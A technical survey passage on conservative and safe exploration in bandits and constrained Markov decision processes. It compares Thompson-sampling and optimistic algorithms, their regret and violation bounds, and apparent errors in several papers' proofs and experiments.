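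Du, Wang and Huang (2021), in *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems*, go further with an algorithm called GenCB. Before each play, the learner checks whether the total reward it has received would still satisfy the constraint if the next play earned nothing. If so, it lets any standard bandit algorithm choose the action. If the baseline pays a known constant reward and no reward is ever negative, the constraint is certain to hold for the rewards received, rather than for their expected values. This is true even if the learner's model is wrong, although the learner may then choose badly. The expected regret is at most that of the standard algorithm plus a term that doesn't grow with T. Du and colleagues used GenCB only with upper confidence bounds, but it would also work with Thompson sampling.

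A company can also loosen the constraint. Garcelon and colleagues consider a manager who checks the total only at fixed checkpoints. Between checkpoints, the learner may fall below the required total as long as playing the baseline until the next check would make up the shortfall. With a check every 100 rounds, b = 0.5 and α = 0.1, it could start with ten trials that earn nothing and then play the baseline 90 times. If the checkpoints are far enough apart, the extra term in the regret bound disappears.

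### LinCCB-TS: Thompson sampling with a budget

All these algorithms were built around upper confidence bounds. Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee (2025), in *Thompson Sampling for Constrained Bandits*, replace the optimistic proposal with a random draw. Their algorithm, LinCCB-TS, chooses among K actions whose features change from round to round, and it knows the baseline's expected rewards. Each round has four steps:

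1. Draw θ̃_t from a Gaussian distribution centred on the ridge estimate θ̂_t.
2. Propose the action x_t with the highest sampled reward, x_t · θ̃_t.
3. Add up the sampled rewards of the learner's own past choices, the sampled reward of the proposed action and the known rewards from baseline plays. Subtract a buffer.
4. Play the proposed action if the result is at least (1 − α)(b_1 + … + b_t). Otherwise play the baseline.

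Step 1 of the printed algorithm gives the covariance as a multiple of Σ̂(t), which is V_t with λ = 1. It should apparently be a multiple of the inverse, because V_t grows with the data and the printed version would add the most noise in the directions the learner knows best. The buffer formula and the LinCCB-TS proofs also omit the inverse, but the analysis of the paper's other algorithm, which handles limited resources, includes it.

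The buffer is necessary because sampled rewards are too high on average. The learner picks whichever action the draw favours, and that is often an action whose value the draw exaggerates. For each past round s in which the learner played its own choice, the buffer contains

(min{√(2d log(t/δ)), √(2 log(tK/δ))} + √(d log(t³/δ)) + 1) · v_t · ‖x_s‖_{V⁻¹},

where v_t = √(9d log(t/δ)) is the scale of the noise in the draw. The first term in the bracket covers the distance between the draw and the estimate. The other two cover the distance between the estimate and the true θ*, and the proof doesn't need the factor v_t for them.

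As printed, the buffer covers only past rounds, so the test counts the proposed action at its full sampled reward, which undermines the safety guarantee. In the first round, the buffer is zero. With d = 2 and δ = 0.05, the sampled reward of an action of length 1 has a standard deviation of 7.3, so it exceeds the required 0.45 about 48% of the time. The learner would then play an action it has no data on, with no budget, and would immediately break the constraint if the action is worthless. The safety proof has the same gap, because it bounds the error for past rounds but draws a conclusion about the new round as well.

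Subtracting a buffer for the new action too would close the gap, but with two actions and the same settings, the learner would then need a few thousand baseline plays before its first trial. Counting the new action as zero, as GenCB does, is much better because it brings that number back to nine.

Leaving this problem aside, the regret bound is

Õ(√T · min{d^(3/2), d√(log K)} + d³Δ_max/(αb_min(αb_min + Δ_min))),

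where Δ_max is the baseline's largest reward gap. The first term is the usual bound for linear Thompson sampling. The second comes from baseline plays, whose number is at most of order

d² min{d, log K} log² T/(αb_min(αb_min + Δ_min)).

This bound has an extra factor of min{d, log K} compared with CLUCB's, and it grows with T because the noise scale v_t does. Much of the difference comes from using sampled rewards in the test. The buffer grows at least like d√n over n of the learner's own choices, while the allowance for received rewards grows like √n. The argument for received rewards holds however the learner chooses its actions, so a Thompson sampling algorithm could also use the test based on received rewards.

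Deb and colleagues motivate their work by the strong practical record of Thompson sampling on unconstrained problems, but they report no experiments. The paper therefore does not show whether LinCCB-TS would explore better than CLUCB or just spend longer playing the baseline.

### What the budget permits

Once the learner has built up enough budget, the constraint allows even a very bad round. If a trial could give a reward of −100, the learner in the running example would first need to play the baseline 2,009 times.

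The constraint also gives weaker protection as the learner improves. Suppose the learner finds an arm worth 0.6 and plays it 10,000 times. The learner's total reward is then 6,000, and the constraint would allow 3,333 worthless rounds in a row. An algorithm with low regret does not need to use most of this allowance, but the constraint permits it. A per-round baseline constraint would prevent such a run, because good rounds could not offset bad ones.

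The sum also includes only what the reward measures, so a company that maximises clicks can satisfy the constraint with a page that gets more clicks but misleads its customers.

### Budgets in Markov decision processes

In a bandit, playing the baseline always adds αb to the budget, but this is not true when actions have lasting effects. For example, if a learner managing a warehouse has let it run empty, switching back to the baseline policy doesn't immediately restore the baseline's usual income, because the policy must first rebuild the stock. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) gave the first analysis of conservative exploration in this setting.

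Garcelon and colleagues require the expected reward of the sequence of policies the learner has used to be at least 1 − α times the expected reward of following the baseline throughout, from the same starting state. Other ways of stating the constraint have drawbacks. Comparing the policies' long-run average rewards would ignore what happens while a new policy settles down. Comparing the rewards actually received would be too strict, since even the best policy can have bad luck. Averaging over everything the learner might have done would require a quantity that the learner cannot estimate well, because it sees only one run.

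Their algorithm, CUCRL2, follows one policy per episode. It proposes an optimistic policy and computes a pessimistic estimate of that policy's long-run average reward. Over n steps, a policy with average reward g earns between ng − h and ng + h in expectation, where h measures how much the starting state can affect the total. The learner has to subtract an h for every past episode, because each one may have started in a bad state. It must also allow for the length of the coming episode, which is unknown in advance, so the algorithm limits each episode to one step more than the previous one.

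This makes short runs of the baseline useless for building a budget. Garcelon and colleagues tested the algorithm on a small inventory problem where the baseline earns 0.565 per step and has h = 0.651. With α = 0.1, each baseline step adds 0.0565, so a baseline episode shorter than 12 steps lowers the budget the learner can prove.

The number of baseline steps can now grow like √T, whereas in CLUCB it has a fixed limit. Total regret is still of order √T, but the bound depends on the longest average time any policy takes to get from one state to another. This time is finite only if every policy eventually reaches every state. That assumption excludes irreversible harm, such as a machine that breaks and stays broken, which safety constraints are often meant to prevent. Garcelon and colleagues leave open whether the assumption is necessary. If the process restarts after a fixed number of steps,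 the problem is much closer to a bandit and the number of baseline episodes grows only like log T.

In the inventory problem, the best policy earns 0.603 per step, so the baseline was already close to optimal. Over 100 runs, CUCRL2 always satisfied the constraint, while the same algorithm without the budget test broke it in many of the first 15,000 steps. CUCRL2 learned more slowly, especially for small α.

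### A shortfall that grows only logarithmically

Requiring a total reward of at least (1 − α)bt after t rounds lets the shortfall against the baseline grow in proportion to t. With b = 0.5 and α = 0.1, the learner may be 500 behind after 10,000 rounds and 50,000 behind after a million. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) limits the expected shortfall to order log T over T rounds. For ten arms with losses between 0 and 1, and a baseline that picks each arm with probability 0.1, the bound is 42 after 10,000 rounds and 56 after a million.

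Their algorithm, DUET, follows a standard learning algorithm (not Thompson sampling) with probability w and the baseline otherwise. It starts with w = 1/2 and an allowance R for the learning algorithm's regret, measured against the best fixed action so far. If the learning algorithm's regret exceeds R, DUET doubles R and restarts with a small w. If the baseline falls more than 4R behind the best action while the learning algorithm stays within R, DUET doubles w. It makes all these comparisons using estimated losses, which it calculates by dividing each observed loss by the probability of observing it.

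So each doubling of w follows a period in which the mixture outperformed the baseline by more than 3wR. The next period can lose at most twice the new value of wR, and the gains from all earlier periods cover all but a small fixed amount of that loss. Another shortfall of this kind can arise each time R doubles, which happens only about log T times. DUET's expected regret relative to the best fixed action is still of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, even if an adversary chooses the losses.

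This protection holds on average over runs, whereas the earlier algorithms satisfy their constraint throughout a single run with high probability. DUET also requires a baseline that already uses every arm from time to time, so it can't protect a hospital that wants to try a treatment it has never given. Hu and colleagues show that if the baseline doesn't meet this requirement, keeping the shortfall logarithmic on every problem can force regret of order T/log T relative to the best action.

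## Staying close to a baseline in every round

A stricter rule than the cumulative budget requires every single action to do nearly as well as the baseline. If b_t is the expected reward of the baseline action in round t, the learner must choose an action x_t with

x_t · θ* ≥ (1 − α) b_t.

*Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits* (Khezeli and Bitar, 2020) introduced this kind of constraint. With a baseline reward of 0.5 and α = 0.2, every action must have an expected reward of at least 0.4. A learner that obeys this rule also obeys a cumulative budget with the same α, because the per-round limits sum to the cumulative limit.

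Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh (2020) adapt Thompson sampling to this rule in *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits*. In a clinical trial, the rule stops the learner from giving the next patient a poor treatment because earlier patients did well. They argue that it also prevents harm to any single patient, which is too strong a claim because the rule limits only a treatment's average effect.

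### Two tests and a fallback

Their algorithm is called SCLTS, for Stage-wise Conservative Linear Thompson Sampling. In each round, the learner knows the baseline action x_b and its expected reward b_t, which lies between known positive bounds r_l and r_h. The learner then takes these steps:

1. Compute the ridge estimate θ̂_t and draw a sampled reward vector θ̃_t around it, as in ordinary linear Thompson sampling.
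2. Find the estimated safe set, which here contains every action with x · θ̂_t − β_t ‖x‖_{V⁻¹} ≥ (1 − α) b_t.
3. Apply a safety test (does this set contain any action?) and an exploration test (has the learner explored every direction enough?).
4. If both tests pass, play the action in the set with the highest sampled reward. Otherwise, play a fallback action, which is the baseline with a small random change.

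The safety test is necessary because the estimated safe set can be empty. In Safe-LTS, this set always contained the action 0, but here that action breaks the limit because it earns nothing. Before the learner has any data, θ̂_t is zero and the worst plausible reward of every action is zero or less, so the set is empty. Even the baseline is excluded, because the confidence set doesn't use the learner's knowledge of b_t.

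The exploration test uses λ_min(V_t), the smallest eigenvalue of V_t, which measures how much the learner knows about its least explored direction. The test requires

λ_min(V_t) ≥ (2Lβ_t/(κ_l + αr_l))²,

where L is the greatest length of an action and κ_l is a known lower bound on the baseline's reward gap. (A learner with no such bound can set κ_l to 0.) The purpose is to make sure that the best action x* is in the estimated safe set. As long as the confidence set is correct, the worst plausible reward of x* is at least x* · θ* − 2β_t ‖x*‖_{V⁻¹}, and the width ‖x*‖_{V⁻¹} is at most L/√λ_min(V_t). The true reward of x* exceeds the limit by its advantage over the baseline plus αb_t, which is at least κ_l + αr_l. So x* passes if 2Lβ_t/√λ_min(V_t) is no larger than this, which rearranges to the test.

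With x* in the set, the usual optimism argument applies unchanged, and the algorithm doesn't need to enlarge its noise by the factor 1 + 2LS/C, as Safe-LTS does. Safe-LTS needs this factor because the best safe action may lie exactly on the cost limit. Here the constraint is a floor on the reward itself, so the best action always exceeds it by at least αr_l, a margin the learner knows in advance. Such a margin also helps Safe-LUCB, which then needs only a short exploration phase.

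### How large the random change can be

The fallback action is

(1 − ρ) x_b + ρζ_t,

where ζ_t is a random vector of length 1 with mean zero. Because θ* has length at most S, the random part can lower the expected reward by at most ρS. The fallback therefore earns at least (1 − ρ)b_t − ρS, and it is safe if

(1 − ρ)b_t − ρS ≥ (1 − α)b_t, or equivalently ρ ≤ αb_t/(S + b_t).

To cover every possible value of b_t, Moradipari and colleagues use the smallest numerator and the largest denominator, setting ρ = αr_l/(S + r_h). This is slightly stricter than necessary. Since b_t/(S + b_t) increases with b_t, αr_l/(S + r_l) would also be safe.

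In the paper's example, x_b = (0.6, 0.5), θ* = (0.5, 0.4), α = 0.2 and S = 1. The baseline's reward is 0.5, the limit is 0.4 and ρ = 0.2 × 0.5/1.5 ≈ 0.067. The fallback's reward is 0.467 on average and 0.424 in the worst direction, which is above the limit because the length of θ* is 0.64, less than the bound S = 1. The guarantee depends only on the bounds S, r_l and r_h, not on any data or confidence set.

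The small random change gives the learner information that repeating the baseline cannot. Repeating x_b leaves V_t at its starting value of 1 (with λ = 1) in the direction perpendicular to x_b. With ζ_t uniform on the circle, each fallback play adds ρ²/2 ≈ 0.0022 on average in that direction. After 10,000 plays, V_t in that direction is about 23, and the uncertainty has fallen from 1 to 0.21. The random change causes an average loss of 0.033 per round compared with the baseline.

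The learner must be able to make these small changes. SCLTS assumes that the action set is convex and contains every vector of length up to 1, so features can take negative values. This assumption might hold for a doctor who adjusts doses around a reference level, but it cannot hold for one who chooses among a few fixed treatments.

### Logarithmically many fallback plays

Rounds where both tests pass contribute regret of order at most d^(3/2)√T, up to logarithmic factors, as in unconstrained linear Thompson sampling. Each fallback play adds at most the baseline's reward gap plus αr_l.

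The number of fallback plays is of order log T. Whenever the learner plays the fallback, λ_min(V_t) must be below the exploration threshold, even if the safety test failed, because an empty safe set cannot contain x*. The threshold grows like β_t², and hence like log t, while each fallback play raises λ_min(V_t) by at least a fixed amount on average. The fallback plays therefore stop once λ_min(V_t) catches up with the threshold. For small α, their number grows like 1/α² if κ_l is positive and like 1/α⁴ if κ_l is zero.

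Khezeli and Bitar's earlier algorithm, SEGE (Safe Exploration and Greedy Exploitation), also mixes a safe action with a random one, but its bound on the number of such plays is of order √T. Its other actions are greedy, with no random draw or optimism, and the learner plays them only if their worst plausible reward is above the limit. The mixed actions therefore have to provide the exploration throughout, and SEGE requires λ_min(V_t) to grow like √t. In SCLTS, the fallback only has to bring x* into the safe set, and Thompson sampling does the remaining exploration.

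This improvement doesn't lower the order of the total regret. SEGE's expected regret is at most of order √T log T, whereas the SCLTS bound is of order √T log^(3/2) T. SCLUCB, a version of SCLTS that uses upper confidence bounds, also reaches √T log T. However, SEGE's proof applies only when the action set is an ellipsoid, while SCLTS allows other convex sets.

At realistic horizons, the constants matter more than the logarithm. In the example with x_b = (0.6, 0.5), let the noise scale be 0.1, T = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, and suppose the learner knows the baseline's reward gap of 0.14. Then β_t is about 1.7 by the end, and the exploration test requires λ_min(V_t) to reach about 194. Each fallback play adds about 0.0022, so this would take about 87,000 fallback plays, far more than the 10,000 rounds available. The theorem's bound on fallback plays is about 210,000. SEGE's requirement is c√t, where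 the user chooses the constant c. With c = 0.5, as in Khezeli and Bitar's simulation, it would stay below the SCLTS threshold until about round 180,000.

### What the simulations show

Khezeli and Bitar compared SEGE with CLUCB, the cumulative-budget algorithm, in a two-dimensional problem where the baseline earned 2.24, the best action earned 2.4 and the per-round limit was 1.79. SEGE stayed above the limit throughout all 250 runs, but CLUCB fell below it early on, as its constraint allows. Staying above the limit made SEGE's regret grow faster than CLUCB's at first.

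Moradipari and colleagues compared SCLTS and SCLUCB with SEGE on 100 random problems at α = 0.2. SEGE's regret rose faster in the early rounds and varied much more from problem to problem. In a separate experiment over 10,000 rounds, SCLTS had lower regret for larger α, because a looser limit let it explore more freely. In the example with x_b = (0.6, 0.5), SCLTS's reward stayed above 0.4 throughout the first 3,000 rounds. It began with fallback actions that yielded about 0.475 and later moved to better ones.

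That last result is hard to reconcile with the algorithm as printed. Since β_t is never below 1 in this problem, the exploration test cannot pass until the learner has played the fallback about 30,000 times, whatever δ is. The safety test alone would pass after about 90 plays, because the baseline points in almost the same direction as the best action and differs mainly in being shorter. The simulation probably used a much weaker exploration test or none. The learner would still be safe, since it would choose only from the estimated safe set, but the regret theorem would no longer apply. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the safe set and the random fallback than for the logarithmic bound.

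### Unknown baseline rewards and separate safety measures

If the learner doesn't know b_t, it can replace b_t with the highest reward that the baseline could plausibly have. In this version, SCLTS2, an action is admissible if

x · θ̂_t − β_t ‖x‖_{V⁻¹} ≥ (1 − α)(x_b · θ̂_t + β_t ‖x_b‖_{V⁻¹}).

The threshold for λ_min(V_t) rises by a factor of (2 − α)², or 3.24 when α = 0.2. SCLTS2 also allows for a baseline reward as high as 1, the maximum possible, which lowers ρ to αr_l/(S + 1). In the example, ρ falls from 0.067 to 0.05, and the main term in the bound on fallback plays becomes about 5.8 times as large. The learner still has to know r_l in advance.

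Much of this extra caution is avoidable. The test uses one worst-case vector for the new action and a different one for the baseline, although both rewards depend on the same θ*. A learner could instead require (x − (1 − α)x_b) · v ≥ 0 for every vector v in the confidence set, and this joint test would be just as safe. For α = 0.2, the baseline would pass it with nine times as much uncertainty as SCLTS2 allows.

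Another version, SCLTS-BF, applies the floor to a separate measure of safety, x · μ*, which the learner observes with noise after each action. The same bounds hold, but only if the action with the highest reward is at least as good as the baseline on the safety measure. This assumption fails if the most effective treatment has more side effects than the current one, which is when a doctor would most want a separate constraint.

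### Learning across several tasks

A hospital group or a streaming service may face many similar problems at once, and pooling the data could shorten the cautious early phase. *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (Afsharrad, Moradipari and Lall, 2025) extends SCLUCB to a network of N learners that exchange information with their neighbours. All the learners play the same action, and the constraint applies to their average expected reward, so an action can satisfy it and still be poor for one learner's users.

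Averaging over N learners should reduce the noise by a factor of √N. In the simulations, going from 1 learner to 10 cut the estimation error after 1,000 rounds from 0.0033 to 0.0011, about as expected. But the error was 0.00055 with 100 learners and still 0.00052 with 1,000. The confidence radius also has two terms that don't shrink with N, and these make up nearly all of the radius with the constants used in the simulations. More learners would therefore hardly shorten the cautious phase here. The algorithm never broke the constraint in the simulations.

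Lin and Moothedath (2026), in *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits*, a paper from May 2026, let each task have its own action and its own constraint. They assume that the reward vectors of J tasks have a common structure,

θ*_j = B w_j,

where B is an unknown matrix with d rows and r columns that all the tasks share, and w_j is a short vector of r numbers for task j. With d = 100, r = 2 and J = 100, the learner has to estimate about 400 numbers instead of 10,000. *Distributed Multi-Task Learning for Stochastic Bandits with Context Distribution and Stage-wise Constraints* (2024), their earlier work on per-round constraints, did not use such a structure and fell back on the plain baseline.

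The new algorithm, Safe-AltGDmin, divides the T rounds into a few epochs. In the first epoch, which lasts √T rounds, every task plays the baseline mixed with a random Gaussian vector. The permitted ρ has the same form as in SCLTS, with S replaced by a high-probability bound on the effect of the random vector. The learner then estimates B and the vectors w_j by alternating gradient steps for B with least squares for each w_j. In every later epoch, each task plays the action that looks best under the latest estimate, and the learner refines the estimate with the new data.

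The algorithm does not test these later actions for safety. Instead, the safety theorem shows that, with enough data, the estimate is accurate enough to guarantee that the greedy action satisfies the limit. Safety therefore depends on the whole model, including the shared structure and the assumption that the features of the chosen actions follow a standard Gaussian distribution. Lin and Moothedath acknowledge that this assumption is restrictive after the first epoch, when the learner selects its actions. In SCLTS, by contrast, the confidence set remains valid however the learner chooses its actions.

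They state a regret bound of order √(rJT) for all tasks together, compared with dJ√T for solving each task separately. The smaller bound treats σ_max, the largest singular value of the matrix of reward vectors, as a constant. But they also assume that every w_j has a fixed minimum length, which forces σ_max to grow at least like √(J/r). Including this growth gives a bound of order J√T, which is still better than the separate bound by a factor of d but is no longer sublinear in the number of tasks. The proof outline also adds up the regrets as if they were mean-zero random errors that partly cancel. Regret in a round is never negative, so the √T rate needs a different argument.

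The experiments are more encouraging, though their conditions were favourable. On simulated problems with 100 features and 100 tasks, Safe-AltGDmin never broke the constraint and had lower regret than SCLTS applied to each task separately. Two methods that ignored the constraint had lower regret than the safe ones but broke it many times. The noise had a standard deviation of only 0.001, so even a few observations were very informative. In a test with film ratings from the MovieLens dataset, Safe-AltGDmin had the best results without any violations, but all five tasks had the same reward vector, the easiest case for a method that shares information between tasks.

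## Posterior sampling for long-run average costs in Markov decision processes

In a Markov decision process, posterior sampling draws a model of how the states change and chooses a policy for it. The simplest constrained versions limit the long-run average cost per step. They need no known safe action or baseline, and they enforce the limit only softly.

### Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning

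The unconstrained method is called posterior sampling for reinforcement learning (PSRL). An earlier researcher had proposed it as a heuristic, and Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013), in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, proved a regret bound for it. Time consists of episodes of fixed length τ, and the process restarts at the beginning of each one. In every episode, the learner takes four steps:

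1. Draw one complete Markov decision process from the posterior.
2. Compute the best policy for it.
3. Follow that policy until the episode ends.
4. Update the posterior with the observed rewards and transitions.

The usual prior for the transition probabilities is the Dirichlet distribution, which extends the beta distribution to more than two outcomes. Suppose an action can lead to three states and the prior is uniform. If the learner has reached them 5, 2 and 0 times, the posterior is Dirichlet(6, 3, 1).

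Keeping one draw for a whole episode lets the learner carry out a multi-step plan. With a new draw at every step, it might head towards one unexplored state and then turn back towards another.

For S states and A actions, the Bayesian regret over T steps is at most of order τS√(AT), up to logarithms.

### The posterior sampling lemma

The proof relies on the same symmetry between the true and the sampled model as in linear bandits. Let H be all the data before an episode, M* the true model and M the drawn one. The posterior is the distribution of M* given H, and the learner draws M from the posterior. Given H, the two models therefore have the same distribution, and

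E[g(M) | H] = E[g(M*) | H]

for any function g that H determines. This is the posterior sampling lemma. It assumes that the prior is correct.

Now let g be the value of the best policy in a model. The regret in an episode is the best value in M* minus the true value of π, the policy that the learner follows. By the lemma, replacing the best value in M* with the best value in M doesn't change the expectation. Since π is the best policy in M, the expected regret is

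E[V_r(π; M) − V_r(π; M*)].

This is the amount by which the drawn model overestimates the performance of the learner's own policy, and it no longer involves the unknown optimal policy. Following π produces data on the states and actions that cause this error, so the error shrinks over time.

The argument extends easily to a cost limit. If π has an expected cost of at most C in the drawn model M, its true expected cost exceeds C by at most V_c(π; M*) − V_c(π; M). This difference is also a prediction error for a policy that the learner follows, and it bounds the violation without the lemma.

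### A linear program for the constrained problem

When the process never restarts, the learner can find the best constrained policy by linear programming. The variables μ(s, a), called occupancy measures, are the long-run shares of steps in which the process is in state s and the learner takes action a. The program is to maximise

Σ μ(s, a) r(s, a)

subject to

Σ μ(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ C,

Σ_a μ(s′, a) = Σ_{s,a} P(s′ | s, a) μ(s, a) for every state s′,

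μ(s, a) ≥ 0 and Σ μ(s, a) = 1.

The second constraint makes the share of time spent in each state equal the share of steps that lead into it. In state s, the resulting policy takes action a with probability μ(s, a) divided by the sum of μ(s, a′) over all actions a′.

Consider a server that is either running or resting. Each running step has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 for heat, while a resting step has neither. When the server is running, the learner can let it continue or attempt a rest, which succeeds with probability θ. After one resting step, the server runs again.

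Let θ = 0.9 and C = 0.6, so that the server may run at most 60% of the time. If the learner always continues, the server runs all the time and breaks the limit. If the learner always attempts a rest, the server runs 1/1.9 = 52.6% of the time, which is less than the limit allows. No deterministic policy of this kind can reach exactly 60%. In the program's solution, the server spends 15.6% of steps running and continuing, 44.4% running and attempting a rest, and 40% resting. The best policy therefore attempts a rest with probability 0.444/0.6 = 0.74 when the server is running.

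The learner solves the program for a drawn θ. If it draws 0.95, it attempts a rest with probability 0.70, and the server actually runs 61.3% of the time. If it draws 0.85, the server runs 58.6% of the time. The resulting policy reaches the limit exactly in the drawn model, so an optimistic draw leads to a violation.

### CMDP-PSRL

*Regret Guarantees for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Long-Term Average Constraints* (Agarwal, Bai and Aggarwal, 2021) combines posterior sampling with this program in the CMDP-PSRL algorithm. The learner knows the rewards and costs but not the transition probabilities. An epoch ends when the learner has taken some action in some state as often during the epoch as in all earlier epochs together. The learner then draws new transition probabilities from the posterior and solves the program again. With 16 states and 4 actions, a million steps contain at most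 about 1,020 epochs.

The theorem assumes that the process is ergodic, meaning that every policy eventually reaches every state and settles into a steady pattern. It also assumes a Slater condition with a minimum margin that shrinks roughly like T^(−1/4). Under these assumptions, the expected regret and the expected excess of the total cost over CT are both at most of order T_M S√(AT), up to logarithms and lower-order terms. Here T_M is the longest expected time that any policy takes to get from one state to another.

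### When the drawn model has no feasible policy

A drawn model may be infeasible, meaning that no policy meets the limit under it. For the server with C = 0.6, this happens whenever the drawn θ is below 2/3. Under a uniform prior, the first draw is infeasible with probability 2/3. After 27 successes in 30 attempts to rest, that probability falls to about 0.2%.

When a draw is infeasible, CMDP-PSRL ignores the constraint until the next epoch. Agarwal and colleagues argue that draws are feasible in all epochs longer than √T, and they count every step of the shorter epochs as a possible violation. With 16 states and 4 actions, this allowance is about 1.02 million steps in a run of one million, which is more than the whole run.

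Ignoring the constraint can also keep the learner from collecting the data that would make later draws feasible. Provodin, Kaptein and Pechenizkiy (2024) show this in *Efficient Exploration in Average-Reward Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, using a problem equivalent to the server, apart from apparent misprints in its transitions. They set the limit to 0.5275, barely above the lowest achievable cost of 0.5263, so a draw is feasible only if θ is at least 0.896.

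After an infeasible draw, the learner follows the best unconstrained policy, which never attempts to rest, so it learns nothing about θ. The next draw again has only about a 10% chance of being feasible, and each epoch is twice as long as the one before. If the learner's first action is to continue, there is a 21% chance that all 14 draws in the first 10,000 steps are infeasible and the server never rests. After a million steps, the chance is still 11%. In the simulation by Provodin and colleagues, which redrew θ at every step, the average cost under CMDP-PSRL also stayed far above the limit.

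They point out that this problem isn't ergodic, because a server that always continues never rests. But ergodicity guarantees only that the learner visits every state, not that it tries every action. Suppose a server that chooses to continue is forced to rest 1% of the time, and the learner knows every probability except θ. The process is now ergodic, but continuing still gives no information about θ. The expected violation can then grow faster than √T, contrary to the theorem. The error is in the feasibility proof, which needs data from a policy with a safety margin but uses the visit counts of whatever policy the learner followed.

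### PSConRL: exploring after an infeasible draw

PSConRL solves the same linear program but explores when a draw is infeasible. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Provodin, Gajane and colleagues, 2023) presented the first version, in which the learner then picks actions uniformly at random. This tries every action but can be very slow. In a 20-step corridor where one action moves forward and the other returns to the start, random choices take about two million steps on average to reach the end, compared with 20 for a direct route.

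In the 2024 version, the learner instead takes the fastest route in the drawn model to the state it has visited least. In the server example, that is usually the resting state, so the learner tries to rest and learns θ. In the simulation, the average cost fluctuated around the limit and the draws settled near 0.9. But this exploration ignores cost, so it may lead the learner to states it has been avoiding because they are dangerous.

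PSConRL also changes when episodes end. It keeps the doubling rule of CMDP-PSRL and adds a second rule, that no episode may be more than one step longer than the last. Provodin and colleagues took both rules from an unconstrained Thompson sampling algorithm that Ouyang and colleagues published in 2017. The second rule sets a maximum length for each episode before the learner makes its draw, so the proof can apply the posterior sampling lemma. The proof for CMDP-PSRL applies the lemma to epochs whose length depends on the draw, which the lemma doesn't allow.

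Both versions assume that the process is communicating: for any two states, some policy gets from one to the other in a finite expected time. The diameter D is the longest of these times when the learner uses the fastest policy for each pair. The 2024 bound on regret and on violation is of order

DS√(AT log(AT)).

In 2024, the known lower bound was smaller than the upper bound by a factor of about √(DS). The constants are so large that, for D = 10, 16 states and 4 actions, the main term in the proof falls below T only after about six billion steps.

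The 2023 bound has the same form, but replaces D with H, a bound on the time between states under any policy for which that time is finite. No finite H satisfies this definition even for the server, whose diameter is only 1.11. A policy that attempts a rest with probability q takes 1/(0.9q) steps on average to reach one, and q can be arbitrarily small.

### How a Slater condition makes draws feasible

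A policy with a safety margin γ in the real model is also feasible in any drawn model that changes its average cost by less than γ. The 2024 proof shows that this happens with high probability once the learner has tried every action in every state √(T/A) times. For the server with C = 0.6, γ is 0.074, and the proof's conditions hold only if T is above about 230 billion, though in practice 30 attempts to rest make infeasible draws rare. With the limit at 0.5275, the margin is only 0.0012, and 59% of draws would still be infeasible after 27 successes in 30 attempts.

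A stronger Slater condition rules out infeasible draws. It requires a policy with a positive margin in every model the prior allows, not just in the real one. Safe PSRL, an algorithm for episodic problems, relies on an assumption of this kind. A Dirichlet prior on all the transitions usually violates this condition, because it gives some probability to models in which no policy is safe.

If the prior is correct, the posterior sampling lemma implies that a sampled model is infeasible with the same probability as the true model. The PSConRL theorem averages over true models drawn from the prior and assumes that each is feasible with a margin, so infeasible samples have probability zero and the learner never needs its exploration rule. The rule matters when the prior includes models that could not be real, as it usually does in practice.

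### Mistakes that cannot be undone

As in conservative exploration, the communicating assumption rules out permanent damage, because D would be infinite if the server could break for good. Ergodicity is stricter, since it requires every policy to recover from every state, even a policy that wasn't designed to.

Without such an assumption, a learner can't keep regret low on every problem. Suppose an untried action either leads to a much better state or destroys the machine, and the learner can find out which only by trying it. The learner may lose all future reward by trying the action or miss the better state forever by avoiding it. Aggarwal, Mondal and Bai (2024), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Average Reward Objective*, describe weakly communicating processes as the largest class for which guarantees can cover every instance. These also allow states that the process eventually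 leaves for good under any policy, but they still exclude traps. Their algorithm for this class has regret and constraint violation of order T^(2/3).

Going from ergodic to communicating processes also creates a problem for the linear program. Suppose a robot can stay in either of two rooms or move between them, and each step in the first room gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. With a cost limit of 0.5, the program has a solution in which the robot spends half its time staying in each room. The resulting policy never changes rooms, so a robot that starts in the first incurs a cost of 1 at every step. Provodin, Gajane and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Posterior Sampling for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by assuming that every policy leads to a single set of recurring states, wherever the process starts. The PSConRL theorems use the same program without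 that assumption.

### Cheap steps offset expensive ones

The papers on PSConRL define violation as the sum of max(0, c_t − C) over all steps, where c_t is the cost in step t, and they define regret in the same one-sided way. No algorithm can keep both sums to order √T in the server problem. Even the optimal policy runs the server 60% of the time, and each running step exceeds the limit of 0.6 by 0.4, so its violation over 10,000 steps is 2,400.

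The proofs actually bound the net total, in which steps below the limit offset steps above it. CMDP-PSRL's guarantee also applies to the net total. Aggarwal and colleagues use a more conservative policy to reduce the net violation to zero, but individual steps can still have high costs.

### Comparisons with optimistic algorithms

In a 2022 study, Provodin and colleagues compared two forms of posterior sampling with three optimistic algorithms on small grids. One form solved the linear program, while the other replaced the constraint with an adjustable penalty on cost, so that each update takes less computation.

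In the two Marsrover grids, a rover travels to a goal and incurs a cost of 1 for each step on a steep cell. In Box, the agent has to push a box out of its way and incurs a cost of 1 for each step that the box is in a corner. The best policy in each grid mixes a fast route that incurs costs with a slower, safe one. Reaching the goal resets the grid, so a box stuck in a corner doesn't stay there forever.

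| Grid | Cost limit | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marsrover 4×4 | 0.2 | 100 | All algorithms approached the optimum, and an optimistic one was fastest |
| Marsrover 8×8 | 0.1 | 30 | Same result, but posterior sampling slowed down considerably |
| Box | 0.2 | 30 | Only posterior sampling reached the optimum |

Provodin and colleagues attribute the slower learning on the larger Marsrover grid to the number of transition probabilities, which rises from 1,024 to 16,384. In Box, the optimistic algorithms found the safe route after about 600,000 steps and then stayed with it. Posterior sampling took somewhat longer to find a sensible policy but then found the best mixture, although the difference in average reward was small.

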